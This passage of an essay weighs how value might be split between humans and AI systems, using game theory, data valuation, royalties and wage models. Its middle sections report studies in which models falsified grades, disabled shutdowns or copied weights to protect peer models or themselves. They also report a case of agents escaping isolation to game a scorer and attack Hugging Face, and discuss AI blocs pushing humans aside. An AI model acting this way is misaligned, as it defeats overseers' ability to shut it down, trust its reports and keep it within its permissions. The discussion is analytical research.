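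Contract rights would also affect coalitions among AI systems. A court that enforces a human's contract with one agent helps the human break up a bloc, but it can help AI systems form one if it also enforces every contract between them. In the example with r at 0.9, enforcing all of those contracts could reduce the human's value from 0.62 to 0.05. A legislature that granted these rights would therefore have good reason to bar courts from enforcing agreements not to deal with humans, as the law already does with many price-fixing agreements. That rule would not stop agents that can bind themselves without a court.

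The case for peaceful trade also depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers but has limited computing power. Suppose an hour of computing can find 100 primes or service 10 servers, while a person can find one prime or service two servers in an hour. For each server serviced, the AI gives up 10 primes and the person gives up only half a prime. Both gain if the AI gives the person more than half a prime but fewer than 10 primes per server.

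### When replacing humans pays more

Comparative advantage means that some trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn enough from it to live on. If the AI can build more machines that service servers at a cost of one prime per server, it will not pay people more than that. A person who services 16 servers a day then earns at most the equivalent of 16 primes a day.

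Suppose the land and electricity that keep this person alive would let the AI find 50 more primes a day. Trading with the person saves the AI at most 16 primes, so it would gain more by taking them. Comparative advantage does not address this choice, because it assumes that both parties keep what they own.

Salib and Goldstein accept that profitable trade could end, but they expect it to last longer than many people assume. They say much depends on which resource limits the AI systems and whether humans need the same one. If the limit is energy and the cheapest way to get it is to cover the Earth in solar panels, people are in danger. If fusion reactors in space are almost as cheap, humans and AI systems may have less to fight over.

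Thompson's model has no such option. It assumes that the AI's income from the zinc falls after it takes everything, because only people produce zinc. If the AI can run the mines with robots, s may be higher than T, in which case the inequality fails for every δ below 1. Patience can even make things worse for humans. Suppose taxation brings in 6 a year, while replacing people brings in 2 in the first year, when the AI has to build robots, and 8 a year afterwards. The AI then prefers replacement if δ is above ⅔. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but in this case that patience would make replacement more attractive.

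Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer a self-sufficient AI. People could still pay an AI that wanted something they owned but could not easily take it from them.

Even a small share of an enormous economy could make people rich. Salib and Goldstein compare humans to South Koreans, who became prosperous by trading with richer economies. Against a single bloc of AI agents, however, a larger total doesn't by itself increase what humans get. Their Shapley value is half of what they add, so if they add 10, they get 5 whether the total is 100 or 10,000.

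Property can protect people better than work. Suppose that together the bloc and humans can earn 100, while the bloc can earn 90 alone and humans can earn 8 from property on their own. Cooperation then adds only 2, and humans get 8 plus half of that, or 9. Property protects them only if the bloc can't seize it. If it can, humans lose the 8, and the bloc may earn more than 100 without them by putting their land and electricity to other uses, which would leave no gain from cooperation to divide.

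Humans can demand more while they are still hard to replace. The human's Shapley value against a bloc is 0.45 when r is 0.1, but only 0.05 when r reaches 0.9. A long-term contract signed early could secure the larger share. But the agents would have the strongest reason to break it later, when r is high and humans may no longer be able to enforce it.

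## Do AI systems side with one another against humans?

When four AI agents bargain as one bloc, the human in the earlier example loses most of the benefit of competition among them. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such a bloc is likely. Dai, who made the case for merging goals, expects AIs to coordinate with one another easily. Others argue that if AI agents could jointly take control of everything, they would have an incentive to push humans aside and divide among themselves the large share they could have left to humans.

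The 2023 forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* questions whether AIs would be especially good at coordinating. Other sceptics accept that they might be, but ask why AIs would side with one another against humans. An agent that manages a bank's loans and an agent that searches for prime numbers have different goals, and each may gain more from a human customer than from the other. Agents that own property also have to fear theft by other agents, so they benefit from laws that protect all owners, including human ones. Every AI will also be overtaken by newer models, which gives it some reason to oppose robbing the weak. The usual reply is that humans may end up with so little to trade or threaten with that AIs could keep such laws for themselves and exclude humans.

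Humans could also pay an agent to inform on the rest. If a plot needs 100 agents to keep quiet, and each independently has a 1% chance of informing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Courts can enforce the humans' offer, while agents that plan to break the law have to rely on promises from partners they know are willing to deceive.

Those who expect a bloc reply that the agents could ensure each of them held some power after a takeover, so they would not need to rely on promises. Humans might also fail to make the offer, or might not be able to tell whether a far more capable informer was telling the truth. A few people could promise an informer money but not lasting legal rights, so their offer would appeal mainly to an agent satisfied with a modest fortune.

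The 63% figure assumes that the agents decide independently. A hundred copies of one model may reason so similarly that nearly all of them inform or nearly none do. Both sides of the dispute could then be partly right, with copies of one model siding with one another while different models compete. In the conquest game described earlier, one human facing three AI agents won 41.5% of the time, which would be surprising if the three had united against the human.

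Few experiments compare how a model treats another AI with how it treats a person in the same position, and that comparison is needed to show that AIs take sides.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in simulated office work. Each model acted as an agent at a fictional company and was given a routine task, such as grading a second agent's answers or clearing an old server. Doing the task as instructed would lead to the second agent's shutdown or the deletion of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All eight models sometimes protected the second agent without being asked to, for example by giving false grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the weights elsewhere.

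The model also learns how it got on with the other agent in earlier trust games unrelated to the task. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, reports trust scores of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Models protected cooperative peers most, with a maximum rate of 99%, but they sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

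Rogelberg (2026) reports several possible explanations in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*. The models may be copying patterns in human writing, or they may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". The researchers also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), tests for solidarity by comparing how models treat an AI peer and a human. In one version, a human employee replaces the AI peer and will lose their job if the model gives them a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. In the original scenarios, the AI peer shares the model's name, as in "Gemini Agent 2", which should have increased its protection if models favored other AIs. The test may have missed a small preference. If it used 50 runs per condition,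 like the rest of the replication, a gap of almost 20 percentage points in a single comparison could be due to chance.

The replication covered five of the eight models and found the same trend in most scenarios, with cooperative peers getting more protection. The rates were less reliable. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter's group reran its own tests on Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, the results also changed.

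Aversion to harm fits the equal treatment of humans and AIs, and it fits the behaviour of two Claude models that sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. It does not explain why cooperative peers got more protection, which looks more like returning a favour. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. According to another model that classified the transcripts, in 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification.

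The scenario may still have encouraged the behaviour, even though the prompt did not mention protecting peers, as Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, points out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). A model that finds a record of friendship with the agent it is about to shut down may infer that the friendship is supposed to matter. The standard prompt also stated that models did not need permission to complete their task.

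In a separate experiment, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave four models decisions about their own shutdown, with and without information about a peer. Adding this information raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. At least one of the four models complied fully, so the behaviour is not universal. In the replication, more reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of peers but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

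Overall, the evidence fits a reluctance to harm familiar colleagues, human or AI, better than it fits solidarity among AIs, although nobody has identified the cause. The motive may make little difference to humans who hope that one agent will report on the others, because an agent that hides a colleague's failing grade out of kindness is still an unreliable informer.

### Preferring text that a model wrote

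A model could also disadvantage people without intending to protect anyone. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, collected 109 product descriptions and 100 scientific paper abstracts, all written by people, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write their own versions. They then asked various models which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. Research assistants also chose between the texts without knowing which ones a model had written.

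The table shows how often each judge preferred GPT-4's version to the human one.

| Judge | Product descriptions | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 52% |
| Research assistants | 28% | 60% |

For products, most models strongly preferred the descriptions that people liked less. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's version, so the models may have picked the better text. Laurito and colleagues therefore infer a bias against humans only in the product experiment. They call their human comparison preliminary because it relied on a small number of choices by research assistants, who could also state no preference.

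The version published in 2025 added 250 film summaries and used five models as both writers and judges. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models favour their own writing in particular. The analysis controls for some texts appealing to every judge and some judges favouring model-written text in general.

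Across the three kinds of text, this extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, also showed no sign of favouring each other's texts. Because this is a new analysis of old choices, it does not show whether the models of 2026 have the same preferences.

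Familiarity may explain the shared taste. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, regardless of who wrote it. The models were also not told who wrote each text, so a person who has a model write their advertisement should get the same advantage as an AI seller. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of using a model to write such text to a tax on taking part in the market.

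They also consider a future in which only AI agents have access to the best models. People would then repeatedly lose business to AI sellers, even if no agent had agreed to exclude them. The outcome could resemble that of an exclusionary coalition, but buying off a member would not fix it. Giving people access to the models, or removing differences in style before a model chooses, might help.

### The agents that joined forces in July 2026

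Agents also cooperated on a large scale without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

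The agents mainly wanted to do well on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Most of this cooperation can be explained without solidarity. The agents faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one could work for all, and the agent that found it lost little by sharing it. They also had no prize to divide, so they didn't face the problem that breaks up coalitions in the game of A, B and C.

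Besides sharing, some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances in order to gather information for the group. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. The recruiters often sought agents with little budget left, or told them they had no score left to lose, so the sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Still, METR found that the agents had a "general inclination to help their 'peers'". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

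This incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents can organise themselves without contracts or instructions. They divided up the work and developed rules for using shared tools, though they also had conflicts and breakdowns. But most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt puts GPT-5.6 Sol's part at roughly 5%. METR noticed that agents often understood one another's terse messages immediately, and suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The incident is therefore better evidence of cooperation between copies of a model than between AIs in general.

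It also lacks a human comparison, because no people on the board needed the same help. It does not show whether the agents would have stayed together if they'd had money to divide, or if a human had offered one of them a reward for leaving.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The counts are approximate, and the motives attributed to the agents come from their written reasoning.

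### When people think a player is an AI

Humans could also be the first to side against AIs. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had people bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, as in the majority game, or all three could agree. Each player saw the others labelled as "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants in the analysis were human, and none knew their own label. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds.

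In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less.

| In mixed groups | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Exclusion accounts for only 29% of the gap. The other 71% comes from worse terms in the agreements that included these players, who earned less even when all three players agreed. The difference appeared in the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI made a similar distinction, as expected, because they were people who did not know how others saw them.

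The gap showed no clear sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. It was about 22 pence per round when two of the three players had the Human label and 12 pence when only one did. It was nearly the same in groups that read that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human, at 15 pence instead of 16. If real agents were treated the same way, the people they bargained for would bear the cost.

The participants were an online sample from the United States playing a simplified game, and a real AI agent might bargain differently from a person labeled as an AI. The experiment also does not show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept a low offer, or thought fairness did not apply to it.

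Treatment like this could give AI agents, or their owners, a reason to deal with one another even without any loyalty between AIs. Players labelled AI averaged 77 pence per round in groups where everyone had that label, compared with 73 pence in mixed groups. The difference is small and comes from comparing different groups, but an agent that maximises its earnings would notice a consistent difference. To lure agents away from a bloc, humans would have to offer them better terms than these players got.

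## How should value made by humans and AI systems together be divided?

Whether the players labelled AI got too little depends on what a fair share would have been. All three players in that game had equal power, so an equal split was an obvious standard. But humans and AI systems that work together usually have different abilities and outside options.

Suppose a human can earn 20 a day alone, an AI system can earn 50 alone, and together they earn 110. Cooperation adds 40 to what they would earn separately. With two players, the Shapley value and the nucleolus both give each side what it would earn alone plus half of that gain, so the human gets 40 and the AI side gets 70.

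Now suppose the system improves until it can earn 85 alone, while the pair still earns 110. The gain from cooperation shrinks to 5, and the human's share falls from 40 to 22.5 for the same work. If joint output had also risen by 35, the human would still get 40. But joint output can stay flat if the system has only learned to do what the human was already doing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the similar point that AI advice helps a person only as far as it adds to what that person already knows.

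The AI side may also include more than one player. Suppose the original 50 required both a developer and the people who supplied the training data. The human then adds 60 when joining last and 20 otherwise, an average of 33.3 across all joining orders.

| Situation | Human | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns 50 alone, 110 with the human | 40 | 70 |
| AI earns 85 alone, 110 with the human | 22.5 | 87.5 |
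| AI earns 85 alone, 145 with the human | 40 | 105 |
| First case, with developer and data contributors as separate players | 33.3 | 38.3 each |

If the data contributors, who are also people, are counted as humans, then humans receive 71.7 of the 110 in the last row, compared with 40 in the first. Somebody has to decide who the players are and what each could do alone before the Shapley value can be used to determine the division.

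### What is one person's data worth?

Dividing the 38.3 among the data contributors requires a value for every subset of the data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines v(S) as the test score of a model trained only on the data in S. The paper's conditions determine each person's value only up to a constant, so someone still has to decide how much money a given test score is worth.

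Computing each value of v requires training a model, so Ghorbani and Zou sample joining orders and stop adding data in each order once the model's score is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset. They tested the method on medical records from the UK Biobank, using 1,000 patients for each of two cancer prediction tasks. Predictions got worse when they removed the most valuable records first, and improved when they removed the least valuable ones.

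In another test, they valued the data from 22 health centres. The Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, perhaps because age, the best predictor elsewhere, did not predict which of its patients developed the disease. A scheme that paid centres strictly by this value would charge Nottingham for having unusual patients.

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, therefore calculate credit while the model trains. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the model to a batch of examples. For each step, v(S) is the amount by which the model's error on a chosen test text would fall if only the examples in S contributed to the adjustment. Because the steps are small, their effects nearly add up, and an example's credit for one step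 is approximately

learning rate × (gradient of the test error · gradient of the example's error).

A gradient lists how the error changes as each model parameter changes. An example gets positive credit when adjusting the model to fit it also improves the model on the test text. This version takes about as long as ordinary training. A more accurate version, which divides credit among near-duplicates, takes about twice as long.

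The researchers tested both on GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one test, they looked for the training text that influenced a new story, which was on a similar topic to a Wikipedia passage in the training data. The more accurate version ranked that passage about 142nd out of 320,000 for its influence on the story, while a method that compares words ranked it about 20,917th. They conclude that some authors deserve royalties even when an output does not resemble their work.

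The method does not measure what contributors could gain by withholding their data, because it follows a training run that used everyone's data. If one archive had been withheld, the developer might have bought another. The method also requires the test text before training starts, but customers make their requests later.

The values also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. The original method assumes a simple rule, but most developers use a more complicated one, Adam. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, valued the same examples by retraining a model under each rule, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since such values vary from run to run. Their corrected method matched the measured effects of single training steps almost perfectly and kept 95%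 of normal training speed, but they too used only small models. If the values do change this much, a contributor's pay could depend on the developer's choice of optimiser.

### Royalties for creators

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying copyright owners a royalty each time a customer pays for a generated picture or text. It compares a model trained on the works of a group S of owners with one trained only on public-domain material. The group's value, v(S), is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first model is to produce the output the customer chose.

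Suppose painter A's works make a picture 8 times as likely, painter B's make it twice as likely, and both together make it 32 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers give values of 3, 1 and 5. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, so A gets 70% of the royalty and B gets 30%.

This calculation needs a separately trained model for every combination of owners, so the researchers recommend it for a few large owners and suggest valuing only a sample of sales. They tested it on four famous painters, the logos of four brands and five collections of text. The painter whose style a picture imitated generally received the largest share.

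When the researchers asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which were not in any of the four brands' data, the four brands received nearly equal shares, which the researchers consider reasonable. But the shares always add up to 100%, even if nobody contributed much, so the scheme could pay a full royalty to owners with little connection to the output. The logarithms are also only a substitute for money, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody knows what a model without A's works would have earned.

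They also suggest setting the developer's share by adding the developer as a veto player. In the example, the developer would get 46.7% of the revenue, A 36.7% and B 16.7%. The more easily the owners can replace one another, the more the developer gets. An owner can also raise its share under this scheme by submitting duplicates, as in the copying described earlier.

Even a good definition of v is of little use if the estimates are too noisy. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that combine a fixed fee with a royalty based on a musician's estimated contribution. The recommended royalty rate is I/α, limited to between 0 and 1, where I measures how well the estimate tracks the true contribution and α measures how much the musician dislikes risk. If I is 0.6 and α is 2, the rate is 30%. If I is close to zero, the musician should receive only the fixed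 fee.

A platform that cares only about profit would always choose the fixed fee, because with a royalty it would have to compensate musicians for the risk. The formula therefore matters only if the platform or a regulator also wants payments to follow contributions.

The researchers tested several estimation methods on a model of recorded music with 22 catalogues and a model of written music with 100. They took the effect of removing a whole catalogue as its true contribution. This benchmark is a difference reward, so two musicians with nearly identical styles can each appear worthless. On the recorded music, the estimates were so noisy that a fixed fee was best for nearly every creator. With one method, the estimates for six of the 22 creators tended to fall when their true contributions rose.

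### Bargaining as a group

A fixed fee still has to be negotiated. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the fee a musician can demand falls as others sign, because their signing improves the AI music that competes with the musician's own, and a musician who refuses to sign may lose sales anyway.

Data contributors who bargain separately are in the same position as the identical sellers who faced one buyer. If a developer would lose nothing by dropping any one of 1,000 contributors, each of them gets nothing in the core, but they could claim a large share if they bargained as a group.

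In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers and artists should bargain collectively through organisations they trust. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition between sellers drives its price towards zero, and people have less reason to produce more. They also want governments to clarify when antitrust law permits such bargaining.

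Their position paper defines no v and tests no particular scheme. They expect estimates of data's value to inform the negotiations. A group would still need a rule for dividing the proceeds, and it may have little control over data that developers have already copied.

Existing deals show why it matters that creators organise. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists 24 major data deals, of which only seven pay the original creators. Journalists at *Le Monde* obtained 25% of the revenue through their union. According to WAN-IFRA (2026), the non-profit RSL Collective wants to offer AI companies one deal in place of thousands of separate negotiations, and to pass the revenue to publishers. Whether the journalists then get paid depends on the publishers.

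Simple rules are easier to compute than Shapley values, but they can create bad incentives. Shutterstock, a picture agency, shares licensing revenue according to how much material each person contributed. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that such a rule can encourage people to upload large amounts of AI-generated material.

Payment can also change the work people do. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside AI-generated content. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays and supplies data. If it has to share its AI revenue, she can afford to stay without selling anything. The platform then raises the price of creators' work, and her customers switch to AI. Both creators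 earn more, even though the weaker one loses her sales. Consumers are worse off. This is a theoretical result for two creators on one platform.

### Wages when AI can do most work

Most people's income depends more on wages than on royalties. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If $4 of computing power can replace an hour of accounting, accountants end up earning about $4 an hour. Growth comes from adding computing power, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

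Labour's share of output can shrink towards zero without wages falling. If total wages stay at 60 while output grows from 100 to 6,000, labour's share falls from 60% to 1%, but workers earn the same as before. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a declining share is more likely to raise wages. If output per worker rises from 100 to 130 while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, the average wage rises from 60 to 65. They estimate that labour's share is above its wage-maximising level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, so more automation should raise wages there.

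These two results don't necessarily conflict. In Autor and Kausik's model, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a certain labour share and fall if the share drops below it. Their evidence comes from past economies, while Restrepo describes an economy in which AI can replace anyone.

Average wages can also hide some workers' losses. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and customer service staff, have to compete with its price. Their wages fall as AI becomes more productive, even if few of them lose their jobs. Their loss resembles that of the human whose share fell from 40 to 22.5. Total output in the model also grows as AI spreads, so policy could leave all workers better off.

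*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero when AI fully replaces people. But its wage equation contains the number of human workers raised to the power β − 1, so when β is between 0 and 1, as is usual, the wage rises as workers become scarcer. The equation cannot describe full replacement, so the zero wage must come from an additional assumption.

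In the example, once the AI can earn more than 90 alone, working with the human no longer adds anything. The human is then left with the 20 they can earn alone, and even that may fall if the AI sells to the same customers.

### Why should humans get a share?

Wage models predict what a market would pay, which may differ from what people are entitled to. The royalty proposals mostly appeal to contribution. *Dream machine* (2026) describes many creators' argument that people whose work shaped an AI output should be identifiable and, where appropriate, paid. Payment by contribution explains why creators have a stronger claim than people who did nothing, but it does little to protect workers whom AI can replace. When the human's share falls from 40 to 22.5, a defender of this standard can say that keeping it at 40 would take 17.5 from whoever improved the system. If the improved system still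 depends on data contributors, their share rises from 38.3 to 44.2, so payment by contribution does not always favour the developer.

Ownership gives people a right to refuse, which contribution alone does not. An author, for example, may refuse to license a book even if it would add nothing to the model. Income from owning AI systems can also replace lost wages. If the human whose share fell to 22.5 owned a fifth of the AI side's 87.5, that person would again receive 40 in total. But dividing value by ownership leaves out people who own nothing. It also assumes that people acquired their property fairly, which is disputed when developers trained their models on other people's work without permission.

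Even those people have a claim based on need. If a person needs 30 to live decently, a share of 22.5 is too small, however it was calculated. Transferring 7.5 from the AI side would still leave that side with 80. Critics can object that this takes money from people who earned it, and that guaranteeing a minimum weakens the incentive to work. The second objection is weaker if AI can do nearly all the work. Once everyone has enough, need does not determine who should get the rest.

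People who appeal to equal standing want more than a minimum. They argue that no one should depend on the goodwill of a few AI owners, and that everyone has a claim to inheritances such as language and science, which no living person created. Wang, Deng and colleagues measure contributions beyond what public-domain material can already produce. On the equal-standing view, everyone should have an equal claim to the value of that material, perhaps as a dividend. A developer can reply that anyone may use the public domain and that the developer did the work of making something valuable from it. This reply is weaker if only a few companies can afford the computing power to do that work.

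A society can combine these grounds, for example by paying royalties and wages, taxing AI profits and guaranteeing everyone an income. It would still have to choose a tax rate, and people who emphasise ownership will want a lower one than people who emphasise equal standing.

### Could an AI system be owed anything?

In the example, the AI side's 70 goes to whoever owns the system. Some would say that settles the division, because contributing value does not by itself create a debt. A tractor adds to a harvest, but nobody owes it a wage. On this view, a system can be owed something only if things can go well or badly for it. There is no agreed way to tell whether that is true of any AI system.

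If an AI system did have interests, it would be hard to justify basing human claims on contribution while ignoring the AI's contribution. The developer could argue that it built the system and paid for its training, but parents and teachers also shape a person's abilities without owning that person's wages. The developer could add that it designed the system to want nothing for itself. That is a good reason to doubt that money would benefit the system, but a less convincing one to deny it any claim, since most people would object to raising a child to be content with servitude.

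Such a system might be owed something other than money. If it could suffer, its strongest claim might be to be spared needless pain. If it had plans of its own, it might have a claim to some computing time. Salib and Goldstein's safety case for AI property rights does not depend on whether AI systems are owed anything, since a payment can be a sensible incentive even if nobody owes it.

People could exploit an AI system that has real claims, or give up resources they need for one that has none. While it remains unclear whether AI systems have such claims, inexpensive precautions against their possible suffering are easier to justify than giving them a large share of income.

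Equal shares would be especially risky. If every running copy of a system had the same claim as a person, an owner who started a thousand copies could leave one human with 1/1,001 of the total. Counting all copies as one claimant would prevent this but could be unjust if the copies had separate experiences. Money paid to a system would end up with its owner unless the system could spend it for its own purposes.
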